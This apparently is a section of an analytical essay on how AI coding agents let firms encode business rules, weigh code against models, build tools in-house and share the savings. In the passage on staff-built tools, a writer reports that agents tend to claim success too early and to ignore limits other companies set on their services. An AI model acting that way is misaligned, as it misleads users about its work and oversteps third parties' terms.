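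### Recovering rules from old code and records

Many of a firm's rules are already in code that nobody understands any more. A bank may calculate a fee with a program from the 1980s whose programmers have retired, and its staff may know only that the fee is correct. An agent can read the program and describe the rule in ordinary language. Alderson finds that agents make it far easier to work on code that is at least three years old and whose original developers have all left. He would rather take over code that a good engineer wrote with an agent than messy, untested code left by a contractor.

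Morgan Stanley has done this on a large scale. The bank told the Wall Street Journal in June 2025 that its own AI tool had reviewed nine million lines of old code that year and translated them into plain-English specifications, saving developers 280,000 hours. By those figures, a developer working by hand would have covered about 32 lines an hour, which is believable for code nobody knows. But the bank would probably never have paid for 280,000 hours of such work, so it may have gained much less than the value of those hours.

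*One Developer Is All You Need* (Vilas Boas, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed account of agents working with old systems. At Itaú Unibanco, a large Brazilian bank, one engineer and four AI agents built a service for signing documents digitally. The bank had planned the project for four people over six three-week periods, and the engineer finished it in three. He let an agent work alone on routine parts such as message queues, but reviewed all code that contained business rules.

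The most common cause of rework was undocumented rules for what data the bank's older systems exchange. The engineer had worked with those systems for four years and could tell when an agent had misunderstood them. Vilas Boas and colleagues conclude that this knowledge and the quality of the written specifications limited what one person could do more than the AI model's ability did. The rework occurred even though agents had helped draft the specifications from all nine of the project's code repositories. Three of the five authors work for the bank, and the engineer collected the data himself.

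A firm with no old program can look for its rules in its records. Given 10,000 past invoices and the name of whoever approved each one, an agent can propose a rule and list the invoices that do not fit it. An accountant can then decide which of those were exceptions and which were mistakes. This method can miss rare rules. A rule that applies to one invoice in 5,000 will appear twice on average in 10,000 records, and there is about a 14 percent chance that it will not appear at all.

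Recovering a rule from a working program does not automate anything new, because a computer was already applying it. The bank benefits when it next has to change the fee, or when it can switch off an expensive old machine. These savings belong mostly to the production effect, which is small according to Hulten's theorem. Only rules that people still apply by hand can add much to the use effect.

### Letting the model apply the rule

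Firms may not need to write the rules as code, because a language model can read an invoice and decide who should approve it. The choice between code and a model affects the cost of each case. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* explains that ordinary software is cheap to copy once it exists, while software that relies on a model incurs computing costs every time the model runs.

At moderate volumes this cost may hardly matter. If a model charges 10 cents a case, 10,000 cases cost $1,000 a year, a tenth of the upkeep in the earlier example. Mistakes can cost far more. If the model gets 1 percent of cases wrong and each mistake costs $200 to put right, the firm loses

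$$10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 200 = 20{,}000$$

a year, which is what it paid the clerks. Clerks make mistakes too, so the firm should compare the model's error rate with theirs.

The firm could also combine the two methods, using code for the 9,000 ordinary cases and a model for the 1,000 exceptions. At the same error rate, the exceptions would cost $2,000 in mistakes and $100 in model fees, instead of $10,000 in clerks' time. The firm would save $7,900 a year after upkeep. But exceptions are harder than ordinary cases, and if the model got 5 percent of them wrong, the mistakes would cost as much as the clerks did.

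Code has another advantage where a firm must justify its decisions. An insurer can test a coded rule on every claim from the past year before using it, and can show an auditor the line of code that rejected a particular claim. The rule also gives identical claims the same result, which a model may not do.

If models become reliable enough to make this unimportant, the argument's second, third and fourth steps would no longer matter, but its conclusion could still be true. Firms would automate rule-based work across many departments without writing much new code. Their return would depend on how much the models cost and how accurately they do that work, and a trial of coding agents among developers would be poor evidence of either.

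### Tools that staff build themselves

The argument, taken to its end, implies that accountants and personnel managers will build their own tools. In Hyperdimensional's *Among the Agents*, a writer on AI policy describes doing this himself. He used coding agents to create, send and track his invoices, and to gather and analyse proposed state laws on AI. He still reads any bill he plans to write about.

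He learned to program when he was young, so he is not a typical office worker. He warns that agents tend to report success too early and to overlook the limits that other companies place on the use of their services. He therefore makes them write a plan first and, for larger projects, a list of features with a way to check each one.

People without that background may not notice when a tool goes wrong. In autumn 2020, Public Health England left nearly 16,000 positive coronavirus tests out of its daily figures because it had used an old spreadsheet format that ran out of rows. No agent was involved, but agents let many more people build tools that can fail without anyone noticing. The managing director of the Hong Kong firm never reads the code his agents write. Forrester warns that the cost of maintaining code nobody understands builds up unseen, and that most chief information officers have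 not decided who is responsible when such programs fail.

Expertise in the work can partly make up for not knowing the code. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) cites the case of a physicist who, while supervising a coding agent, spotted an invalid calculation that had passed the numerical tests. An experienced payroll clerk might catch a wrong overtime payment in the same way. She is less likely to notice that the program has left everyone's salary in a file the whole company can open.

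A firm can reduce the risk without forbidding such tools. It could let staff build anything that reads data and saves them time, but require a developer's approval for any tool that pays money, changes records or handles personal information. These approvals would take up reviewers' time, which is already short at many firms, so the firm should count those hours in the cost of each tool.

### Building software instead of buying it

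The most widely quoted sign that firms are using agents in this way comes from McKinsey's survey of 1,719 people, in which 32 percent of respondents said their organisations had built some software instead of buying it. Tinkoff and colleagues put the question only to respondents whose organisations regularly use AI. The share was 41 percent in technology, 39 percent in healthcare, and 38 percent in both professional services and energy. It was 19 percent in insurance and 17 percent in the public and social sector.

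If cheap code mattered most where work consists of applying rules, insurers and public agencies should be near the top, but they are not. Only 40 respondents came from insurance, so the insurance figure could easily be off by ten points. Regulation may also slow these organisations down. Still, the pattern does not support the argument.

Ellison reports that nearly half of the AI high performers in the same survey had skipped a purchase, compared with 31 percent of other respondents. Building software may have helped the high performers, or they may have more developers.

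A single cancelled purchase is enough to count towards the 32 percent. As Malo and colleagues note, the answers do not show how much spending the firms avoided or whether the replacements work. For a proper comparison, they propose adding up every cost over the period in which the firm would use the software. In simplified form, building is cheaper if

$$\underbrace{B + V + M}_{\text{build, verify, migrate}} + \underbrace{R}_{\text{hosting and upkeep}} + \underbrace{F}_{\text{expected failures}} < \underbrace{P}_{\text{subscription}} + \underbrace{I + A + S}_{\text{integrate, administer, lock-in}}$$

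Lock-in is the cost of depending on one supplier. Agents clearly reduce $B$, but Malo and colleagues treat the effect of agents on checking, upkeep and failures as an open question. The firm also has to reproduce only the functions it uses, so it may be able to replace a large product with a small tool.

The Craft suite, an open-source attempt to recreate well-known office and design programs, shows how far $B$ can fall. Its contributors and their agents produced 12 applications and 2.6 million lines of code in 12 days of public work this autumn. According to the project's own roadmaps, the median application is 50 percent ready for real use.

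Replacing a purchased product often automates nothing new, because the old product was already applying the rules. The firm saves the subscription fee, which is a return on investment, but its staff's work may not change. Such a replacement supports the argument only if the new tool also takes over work that people did by hand. The Hong Kong firm may be an example, since its managing director values the speed of systems that match how his company works more than the tens of thousands of dollars a month he saves on licences and fees.

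Even that saving depends on how he pays for AI. His system uses 250 million tokens a day on four flat-rate subscriptions. At an assumed average price of $2 per million tokens, metered use would cost him $15,000 a month.

A survey of developers by the website Stack Overflow fits the argument more closely. Malo and colleagues report that of 13,338 respondents who build software in-house, 77.3 percent write small scripts and 63.0 percent make internal tools for their team, while only 18.6 percent are replacing a paid product. A firm would use scripts and team tools to encode rules that it used to apply by hand. But developers wrote plenty of both before agents existed, and these figures do not show a change.

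National statistics do not show a shift towards building software in-house either. They divide software investment into packaged products, custom work by outside suppliers and own-account software, which a business develops itself (Maharaj, Forshay and Janocha Redmond, 2026, *AI and the rise of software investment*). According to Malo and colleagues, the own-account share of American software investment fell from 14.0 percent in 2022 to 13.3 percent in 2025, while the packaged share rose from 46.3 to 49.6 percent.

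These figures could miss a lot of the software that firms build. Statisticians value own-account software by what firms pay their developers, so the total does not change if the same developers build twice as much. The total probably also leaves out a leave calendar that a personnel manager builds in an afternoon. The series ends in 2025, when many firms had barely started using agents.

Sellers describe a much faster change. In a survey by EY (2026), 87 percent of senior leaders at organisations investing in AI said they had deployed or were piloting programmes to build their own software with AI. The question did not separate deployed programmes from pilots. EY advises companies on such projects, so it benefits if executives believe their competitors have already begun.

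The single cases show that a small firm can build a personnel system in two days and that one engineer can do a project planned for four, but they don't show how often such attempts succeed. Forrester's account of the Hong Kong director came from a meeting at an event for AI enthusiasts, where people whose systems had failed were less likely to present them. None of the cases includes a similar firm that kept its old software, and most describe the first weeks or months, before upkeep becomes expensive.

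### Who keeps the savings

Hitt and Brynjolfsson's argument about computers also applies here. A firm that automates a rule keeps the saving only until its rivals do the same. Suppose ten freight companies each spend $2 on checking a customs form, and one of them cuts the cost to 50 cents. It earns an extra $1.50 a form at first. If the other nine can have an agent write the same program for $5,000, competition will probably lower the price customers pay by about $1.50 a form.

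Cheap code speeds this up. When an application cost $50,000, smaller rivals could not afford to copy it, which protected the first company to build one. Daniotti et al. describe the same process in the market for code, where a lower price saves buyers money and reduces the profits of the people who write the code.

This objection applies to promises of lasting profit, not to the claim that the gains will spread. If freight gets cheaper, every business that ships goods is better off, including those that have never used an agent. The freight company that automates first should count the full $1.50 a form in its budget only until it expects its rivals to catch up.
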